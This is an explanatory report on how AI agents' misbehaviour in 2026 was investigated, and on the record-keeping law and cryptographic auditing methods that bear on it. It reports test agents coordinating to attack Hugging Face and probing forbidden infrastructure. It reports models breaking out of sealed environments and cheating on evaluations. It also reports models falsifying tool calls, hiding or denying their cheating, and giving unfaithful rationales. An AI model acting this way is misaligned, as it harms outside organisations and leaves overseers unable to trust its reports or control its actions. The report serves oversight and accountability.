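Hugging Face began its investigation without access to the agents' transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI switched the safety filters off. Anyone who may have to investigate a security incident should therefore check beforehand whether their model will process the evidence.

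In late July, Hugging Face published a fuller timeline. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from logs the agents left on a code sandbox, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, the highest being 7,677 on 11 July. Activity on the agents' message board peaked on the same day, so there are two separate records of the attack being most intense then.

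The timeline gives exact start and end times, which the transcripts couldn't provide. But it describes the attacker as a single autonomous agent, although about 700 agents took part, and on 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Neither company needed the agents' reasoning to establish who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation.

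OpenAI's report covers the longest period, from 20 April, when agents wrote the first file to the internal service, to the clean-up on 20 July. It also draws on a review of reasoning from millions of earlier runs, which found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure at a higher rate as training went on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the prompt given to the agents, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. Readers must therefore take more of it on trust than Hugging Face's timeline, which includes code and system evidence.

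| Investigation | Main evidence | Motive it reported | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | Stealing solutions | No reasoning |
| Wijk and colleagues | Transcripts with raw reasoning, and the message board | Mostly learning how to fool the scorer | Six days, and a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its own systems and millions of runs | Finding or stealing solutions | The company was investigating itself |

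OpenAI's report is the most useful of the three on why nobody stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert about agents in the same benchmark. Staff traced it to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and saw no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the service behind the board, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that agents were coordinating. Some people had read part of the evidence, but no rule required them to treat messages between agents as an emergency. OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company has tested that claim.

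### Anthropic's search for similar incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing transcripts of its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic found three incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

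The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went undetected for about three months, although the transcripts were in storage all that time. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted the delay and argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incident.

The review also missed an incident. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, it covered the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed involved internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found another batch that also involved internet access. This batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system.

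Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first pass looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check. A search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time.

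In both Anthropic's first search and the early work at OpenAI, the largest known omission came from transcripts that nobody had included in the review, so a better reviewer would not have helped. At OpenAI, the message board exposed the omission. Anthropic found its missing batch by chance while preparing material for an outsider. A company could reduce the risk by having the system that launches its agents keep a complete list of runs, and by checking every search against that list.

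### The UK institute's review of cheating

AISI ran its automated monitor across its cybersecurity evaluations rather than starting from an incident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating means taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system that was not the target.

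One case resembles the start of the Hugging Face incident. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI then asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it acceptable, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Auditors should therefore not use an agent's later answers in place of the stored run.

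The stored reasoning also had large gaps. Models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because the model itself determines when to reason. Confidentiality kept AISI, a government institute, from getting full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It therefore left both models out of this part of the analysis, although it could still count their attempts to cheat.

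AISI estimated the monitor's miss rate from cases that people had found by hand, which are more likely to be the obvious ones. If the monitor has trouble with the same subtle cases as people do, its true miss rate is higher than the estimate. AISI also manually reviews transcripts for its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

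### Why these cases do not give a rate

A company can't use any of these investigations to estimate how often its own agents will misbehave. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case were selected mostly because the agents used the message board, so the finding that 7% of them contain falsified tool calls applies to that group, not to agents in general or even to all the agents in the test. OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents it launched, but if it was 30,000, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them.

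The incident rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which runs are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search added a vast number of transcripts from settings where a model had little or no chance to break into anything, not because the models became safer. A meaningful rate would count only the runs in which the agent had that opportunity, and Anthropic would have to identify them.

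Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had unusually large budgets, some impossible tasks and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using its production instructions and harness can reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Incidents also become public only if someone detects and discloses them, so a company that never searches its stored runs will have none to report. Anthropic's four incidents came to light because OpenAI's did.

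## Legal texts and rulings on keeping and disclosing records

Anthropic was able to find a January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. The law can require a company to create such records, keep them, or disclose them, and none of these duties implies the others. For example, a court can order a company to hand over its logs, but the court will get nothing if the harness never wrote any.

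### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The rules would not normally cover an agent that compares stock with demand.

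The Act divides the duties between the maker, which is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. The maker often gets the underlying model from another company. Two of the main provisions appear in the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26*. The others are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text.

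| Duty | Article | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Create | 12 | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Keep | 19 (maker) and 26 (deployer) | Each keeps the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| Show | 21 (maker) and 26 (deployer) | The maker gives an authority access to logs under its control on a reasoned request, and the deployer cooperates with authorities |

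Article 12 requires systems to be built so that they can log, but it does not expressly require anyone to turn the logging on. Other provisions narrow this gap. The maker's instructions must, where relevant, describe how to collect and store the logs, and deployers must follow those instructions.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Anthropic's January incident came to light about seven months later, when a company that kept its logs for only six months could already have deleted the relevant one.

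None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to slow preparations by national authorities.

The rules will cover a system already on the market on those dates only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use a hiring agent launched in November 2027 for years without any duty under the Act to keep its logs. Replacing the agent's model with a newer one would bring it under the rules if that counts as a significant design change.

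The Act also excludes most testing before a system goes on the market. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face mostly used an internal research model, so a similar test in the EU would probably fall outside the logging rules even after 2027.

### Whether "events" include a program or written reasoning

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its use, but it does not define "event". *Record-keeping*, a practical guide from the appliedAI Institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

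Article 12 gives a detailed list of required log contents only for remote biometric identification. The logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include program code or the reason for a match.

A control program that developers wrote in advance fits better in the technical documentation than in the log. According to the recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), this documentation should describe the system's algorithms. The maker must keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The log then only needs to identify which version of the program ran.

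There is a good case that Article 12 covers programs that the model writes during a run, which documentation written before release can't contain. Running such a program is an event in the ordinary sense of the word, and if the program decides which applicants to reject, nobody could supervise the agent properly without seeing it.

The case for written reasoning is weaker. Reasoning in which an agent recognises that it lacks permission would help someone identify a risk. But a maker could reply that a log of inputs, actions and approvals serves the same purposes, and that the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not apply yet.

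Critics who want fuller logs don't necessarily want the model's reasoning recorded. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and human oversight, which these logs miss.

### When another company runs the model

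Suppose a software company sells employers a hiring agent built on a hosted model that returns its reasoning encrypted. If the encrypted blocks count as logs, the software company has to keep those it controls and give them to an authority on request, but the authority couldn't read them. The company that runs the model neither makes nor deploys the hiring agent, so Articles 19 and 26 don't require it to keep a readable copy.

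Article 25 may offer a way around this. The maker and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The July regulation lets authorities fine companies that do not. Article 25's trade-secret clause refers to other paragraphs, not the paragraph requiring this agreement, but ordinary trade-secret law still applies. However, the agreement has to cover only what the maker needs to comply, so if "events" do not include reasoning, the supplier can keep withholding it.

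When one company develops both the model and the system, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the system, with some exceptions. The July regulation lets the Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, and to provide access to the system and explain it. This power does not depend on the meaning of "events", so it could extend to raw reasoning that the company still holds, though it can't recover reasoning the company has deleted. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the power would not directly help a customer who sues for damages.

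### The right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained this right in a case where an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient.

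An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer this information, or at least not properly explaining why it couldn't. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* recounts that the City Council of Vienna then had to enforce the decision. Dun & Bradstreet maintained that its algorithm was a trade secret, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

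On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). One suitable method may be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand the decision from it.

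A company that considers some of this information secret, whether the secret is its own or a third party's, must give the information to a court or data protection authority. The court or authority weighs the person's right to understand and challenge the decision against the owner's interest in secrecy, then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

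The CJEU ruling requires companies to show information first to a neutral body and then perhaps to the person affected. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how companies should consult an authority, and more work for the authorities.

### The ruling applied to an agent

Suppose a phone operator replaces the credit score with an agent on a hosted model, and the agent rejects a customer. If a logged program made the decision, the operator can rerun it with different data. For example, if the program rejects anyone with more than two late payments, the operator can tell a customer with three that two would have been acceptable, which explains the decision far better than a copy of the code would.

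If the model made the decision directly, the operator can rerun the agent many times with and without the late payments. If it rejects the customer in 19 of 20 runs with them and in 2 of 20 without them, the late payments clearly affect the decision.

Raw reasoning would not be enough by itself, because the Court requires the principles "actually applied", and a model's reasoning can leave out what drove its decision. But it could reveal a factor the operator had not thought to test, such as a guess about the customer's health, so the customer has a reasonable argument for access to it.

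An operator may reply that the model's provider treats the reasoning as confidential. Under the ruling, that reply doesn't settle whether the operator must disclose it, because a court or authority has to weigh a third party's secrets too. But Dun & Bradstreet had its own algorithm and could hand it over, whereas the operator has only an encrypted block that neither it nor a judge can read, so the judge can't weigh the contents. The question of whether a model provider would have to decrypt such a block did not arise in the case.

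If the judge could read the text, the provider's concern about copying would count more against giving it to the customer than against showing it to the judge. The judge could then reasonably give the customer a description of the factors instead. If the provider had kept no copy, there would be no text to disclose and so no interests to balance. The operator would probably still owe the customer an explanation, because the duty rests on the company responsible for using the customer's data, and that company chose a model whose reasoning it couldn't read.

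The AI Act contains a similar right. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets people affected by certain high-risk systems obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it may have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

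Both rights concern decisions about individuals, so a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier can't use either to get an explanation from the model's provider.

### The orders on ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can oblige a company to keep and disclose records even where no statute requires it to have them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of whether it had reproduced their articles.

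In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) therefore ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

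The order covered only future deletions, so it could not recover chats that OpenAI had already destroyed. It also did not specify whether "output log data" included reasoning that users never see.

According to the news article *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, OpenAI objected on its users' behalf that the order, which covered deleted and temporary chats, broke with long-standing privacy norms and with what users expected from the terms of service. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections, noting that the user agreement allowed OpenAI to retain data for legal proceedings. That may be a sufficient legal answer, but few people who open a temporary chat expect it to be kept for a copyright dispute between other parties.

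The May order required OpenAI to keep the logs but not yet to disclose them. News reports sometimes confuse the two duties. For example, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025) describes the May order as covering 20 million chats, but that was the size of a sample that Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's objection that it knew of no court "ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

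PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles, and to supply general data on how people used ChatGPT. Wang instead required the whole sample. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, she considered the logs relevant both to the alleged copying and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports.

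An auditor has good reason to prefer a complete sample to the results of a search run by one side, as the gaps in OpenAI's first set of Hugging Face transcripts showed.

Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* describes three limits on the disclosure. OpenAI had to remove identifying information, an existing court order protected the logs, and some of the confidentiality terms allowed only the lawyers access. Wang also noted that the sample was small compared with the "tens of billions" of records that OpenAI stores. Twenty million is at most 0.2% of that total.

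In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. They are hard to replace because tests of the current product couldn't show how often ChatGPT reproduced such text without the filter. An agent's logs are also hard to replace once its provider has changed the model.

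A court could use similar restrictions for an agent's transcripts, including any raw reasoning that the provider still holds. Removing identifying information would be harder because names and account numbers are often the evidence in a dispute over a payment, while the user's identity rarely matters when deciding whether ChatGPT copied an article.

### Accountability when nobody can monitor the AI

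Legal duties to keep and disclose records are of little use if the records reveal nothing. In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that scrutability must not be sacrificed for greater capability. They begin with recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. Another is an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only months later.

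Their argument is strongest where a legal rule depends on what someone knew or intended. The written reasoning helped to show this in the Hugging Face case. If newer models write less reasoning, or put innocent explanations in it, investigators will lose that kind of evidence. Keeping records longer would not help, because the model would never have written the missing text.

The main objection is that the law holds people and companies accountable, and can do so without any record of a machine's reasoning. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite whatever the dog's motive. If companies were liable for all the harm their agents caused, a victim would need to prove only what the agent did and whose it was. A company could even use an agent's innocent-looking reasoning as an excuse.

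The objection is convincing about compensation, but less so about whether a company ignored a warning. Readable reasoning from earlier runs, like the reasoning OpenAI reviewed after the Hugging Face attack, can help a court decide what a company could have known beforehand. It can also help the company prevent the next attack, which a rule about who pays does not do by itself.

### The Singapore Consensus

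The clearest call for a record of reasoning comes from guidance rather than law. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities for AI safety and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

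To achieve this, agent developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces". The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Developers should also let users inspect what the agent did for them, and deployers should protect the logs from tampering. The principle therefore covers all three duties but gives no retention period.

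The request is hard to meet in full. An agent developer can't log raw reasoning that the model's provider withholds. The guidance on resisting attacks includes a separate task for model developers, but the guidance on auditability does not. Even raw reasoning may not show how a retrieved document influenced a decision. The companion report also claims that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. But Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires automatic recording, does not mention protection against tampering.

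The Consensus could have some legal influence, even though it describes itself as "not a policy document" and no regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the help that a model's supplier agrees to give the maker of a high-risk agent must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The maker could cite the Consensus as evidence that this now includes logging reasoning, although the supplier could reply that a summary of the reasoning is enough.

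## Ways to let auditors check reasoning that stays confidential

A provider that won't publish raw reasoning can let an auditor confirm particular facts about it or read it under restrictions. The methods range from storing a hash to proving mathematically which model produced a response. They differ in what the auditor learns and whom the auditor has to trust.

### Redaction and stored hashes

The simplest method is to redact the sensitive passages. The auditor then has to trust whoever redacted them, because a gap in a log doesn't show whether the missing text mattered. A stored hash of the original helps a little, since anyone who later obtains the original can check that nobody has changed it.

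*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and was due to expire on 29 September 2026. It proposes a log format that bans raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes of them instead. The log also contains a hash of each tool call's arguments and, optionally, a hash of the model's reasoning. Other fields stay readable. In the sample log, an agent transfers £500, and an auditor can read that the decision was "approve" and which policy applied, but the reasoning appears only as a hash.

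If the company later hands over the reasoning, the auditor can hash it and check that it matches the log. Without the text, the auditor learns nothing about the agent's reasons. Sharif lets companies keep raw data in a separate, restricted system but doesn't require them to. A company that uses a hosted model may be able to hash only a summary or an encrypted block.

Hashes are also bad at hiding short texts. If an agent's whole output is either "approve" or "reject", anyone with the log can hash both words and see which one matches. In the draft's own sample, the reasoning hash starts with the same 16 characters as the hash of the digit "1", and one of the input hashes matches the word "test". These are only placeholders, but real payment details can be guessable too. With 1,000 possible suppliers and a million possible amounts, one computer could try all billion combinations in under three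 hours, at the draft's figure of about 0.01 milliseconds per hash.

The same weakness affects deletion. When someone uses their legal right to have data erased, the format replaces the record with a marker that keeps the record's hash. Anyone who guesses the deleted contents can use the hash to confirm the guess, so Sharif's claim that this replacement removes all personal data seems too optimistic.

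*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also combines hashes and redacted summaries with pointers to fuller logs that have stricter access controls. A company can give an outsider a signed pointer and a few harmless fields, which let the outsider verify the link without reading the contents. The system can also log each export of evidence to show who inspected what.

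### A salted commitment, step by step

Adding a random number, called a salt, to text before hashing it stops people from guessing the text behind the hash. Only the provider has the raw reasoning, so the provider has to salt and hash it when the model responds. For example, if an agent pays an invoice after reasoning, "No approval on file, but we know this supplier," the provider would salt and hash that sentence.

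1. The provider picks a random 256-bit salt, r.
2. It computes c = SHA-256(r, response identifier, reasoning). Suppose the result, shortened, is 8d2e.
3. It sends 8d2e to the customer with the response, and the customer's harness stores it. The salt and the reasoning stay secret.
4. Months later, someone disputes the payment, and the provider gives the salt and the reasoning to an authorised auditor.
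5. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that the result is 8d2e.

Until step 4, nobody can test a guess at the reasoning, because they would also have to guess the salt. After the dispute begins, the provider can't change the text to "The approval is on file", because the hash would no longer match. It can't substitute the reasoning from a different response either, because the hash also covers the response identifier. If the provider refuses to reveal the text or has lost it, the auditor still knows that the provider committed to a specific text.

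A provider could also commit to each paragraph separately, using a different salt for each. It could then reveal the paragraph about the approval and withhold the others, and the auditor would know how many it had withheld.

The encrypted blocks that customers already store come close to a commitment, but the auditor would have to trust the provider about what a decrypted block contains. The provider could combine the two by putting the salt inside the encrypted block. It could then open the commitment later while keeping only the decryption key, which would suit customers who don't want the provider to retain their data.

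The commitment doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run all reasoning through a second model that tidied it up, then commit to the tidied version. The commitment also can't prove that the reasoning is faithful. When a patient's opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answer, the model gave a rationale that made the answer look independent of that opinion, and a commitment would have preserved that rationale.

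### Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 19 November 2026, describes who should hold such records. In this design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction, and a separate auditing service collects the records. If an agent adds an event to a calendar, for example, the calendar service records the request it received, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's version.

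Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish two kinds of assurance. Attestation is evidence about the software and machine that produced a record, while registration in an append-only public log shows that the record existed at a certain time. A company can register only a hash of the record and keep the text elsewhere. They also want companies to be able to encrypt sensitive tool results for one named auditor.

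Even when a log contains only hashes, each registration reveals that an interaction took place, and the identifiers that link records can reveal who took part and how large the job was. A competitor who saw that a company's purchasing agent had contacted one supplier forty times in a day could learn a lot without reading any messages. One remedy is to replace the identifiers with meaningless ones when records leave the company. The design doesn't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

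### Server-verified action claims

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, July 2026) describes a way to check tool calls without using the model's reasoning. Before each call, the agent fills in a form stating what the user wanted, which tool it will use, what the call will change, which rules allow it, how risky it is and whether untrusted text was involved. A server treats these entries as unproven claims and compares them with facts it holds independently, such as the user's recorded request, the current policy and the call's actual arguments.

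If a claim contradicts an important fact, the server denies the call. If something is uncertain or missing, a person has to review the call. Even a good explanation can never permit an action that the ordinary rules forbid.

For numerical limits, the number claimed must not exceed what the user authorised, and the number in the call must not exceed the number claimed. For example, if a user lets an agent export up to 500 customer records and the number claimed is 200, the call must not export more than 200.

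| Records in the call | Maximum the agent claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | Passes this check |
| 300 | 200 | Denied, because the call exceeds the claim |
| 800 | 800 | Denied, because the claim exceeds the user's limit |

In the last row, the agent describes its action accurately. The server catches the problem only because it has its own record of the user's limit.

For each call, the server stores the results of 18 checks, the values it compared, and hashes of the request, policy and arguments. An auditor can rerun the rules without seeing prompts, documents or reasoning, as long as the underlying facts are still available. The auditor has to trust that the server recorded those facts correctly and that the agent couldn't bypass the server. The record shows whether the action fitted the request, but not why the agent chose it.

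Zhu and Wang tested the checks on 136 scenarios they had written. The full set of checks allowed none of the 96 clear contradictions. A rule that accepted any non-empty explanation allowed 60, and checks that compared the claims only with the call allowed 35. But the expected answers came from the same rules as the checker, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules. It doesn't show whether those rules would catch real attacks.

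They also asked four models to fill in the form. The result matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts. Two models were right every time, while one was right in only 7 of 24 attempts, mostly because it produced invalid forms. After feedback, the number of matches fell to 66. In another test, based on a public benchmark, the checks denied all 12 attacks, but an existing rule that sent risky actions to a person would already have stopped them.

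The design is sensible, but nobody yet knows how well it works in practice. The evaluation involved no real actions, human reviewers, or attackers who adapt to the checks, and it left out the stage where a person approves an action that the server has held for review. The code is not public.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program when it loads. It can sign a statement containing this hash and a hash of the program's input and output, and an auditor can verify the signature. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this method to show that a public safety check ran on an agent's response while the agent stays private.

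A provider could use the same arrangement for confidential reasoning. A public program would take the reasoning and the salt as secret inputs and confirm that they match the commitment in the customer's log. It would then answer a fixed question, such as whether the reasoning mentions a missing approval, and release only the answer. If the program used a language model to judge the text, its answer could be wrong, as the reviewer in AISI's test often was. The provider would also have to limit the number of questions, because enough yes-or-no answers could reveal the text.

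Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed NVIDIA's B200 chips by only about 1–3% when well configured, but by 30–40% with standard settings. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users on the older H100 and recommends measuring each model separately.

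The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) acknowledges of its own design. The auditor also has to know which program the hash refers to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that if the program is secret, a language model could inspect it inside the isolated area and publish a verdict tied to the hash. A chip will run a harmful program as reliably as a good one, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that neither secure hardware nor an audit trail can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

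### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and later proves that those weights produced a given response from a given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. However, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that such a proof doesn't guarantee that the model does as much computation as its advertised size suggests.

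Until recently, such proofs took too long to compute. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical, citing a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) save far more time by checking only randomly chosen paths through the network. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) also checks samples, and aims to cover hidden reasoning.

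| System | Model | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, measured by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Random paths, Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 6 milliseconds to commit to the computation | Not fully |
| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve, described by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters | One H100 chip proves about 111 tokens per second | Yes |
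| FlashProve-Next, Song | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof | Designed to |

The tests used different chips and proved different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. Sable checks every generated token exactly, so it would expose even a single altered word. But it proves the output of an integer version of the model. That version's most likely next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time, so the provider would have to serve the integer version to customers. Sable's proofs also leak information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token.

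Song's system most closely fits the problem of confidential reasoning. It works with the model as the provider normally runs it. The proof is meant to show that the committed model produced the visible answer from hidden prompts and reasoning, without revealing either. If the proof also covered the salted commitment, an auditor who later read the reasoning would have evidence that most of it came from that model, not from a second model that edited it.

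Proving that most tokens followed the sampling rule may not be enough, because an audit may depend on one sentence. By default, the system tolerates violations in just under half of the generated tokens, which is reasonable for Song's purpose of catching providers who secretly use a cheaper model. Even with the limit at 10%, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work, someone could change 99 tokens in a run of 1,000, enough to remove every mention of a missing approval. Song also hasn't finished the formal argument that the faster version of the system hides everything it should.

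Some useful proofs don't involve running the model's computation through a proof system. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) describes proofs about the messages that agents exchange. These proofs add less than 4.14% overhead to communication. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a proof that a logged output matches a rerun closely enough. Only a named auditor can verify this proof, without seeing the prompts or outputs.

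*VET Your Agent* (2025) notes that these techniques authenticate a single run of a fixed program, while an agent combines models, tools and sometimes people. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) observes that a model can compute a false statement correctly. A model can likewise produce a misleading account of its motives, and a valid proof would show only that the model produced that account.

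### Arrangements for reading the text

When an auditor doesn't know exactly what to ask, someone has to read the reasoning. Providers could allow this in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the auditor learns | Whom the auditor must trust | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading on the provider's premises | The full text of the runs supplied, for a limited time | The provider, to supply every relevant run | From the public, whatever the provider redacts |
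| Access for accredited auditors | The full text, examined with the auditor's own tools | The provider, to supply every relevant run | The text, from anyone without accreditation |
| A key held by a third party | The full text of the runs the key holder unlocks | The key holder, and the provider to have encrypted the real reasoning | All other runs |

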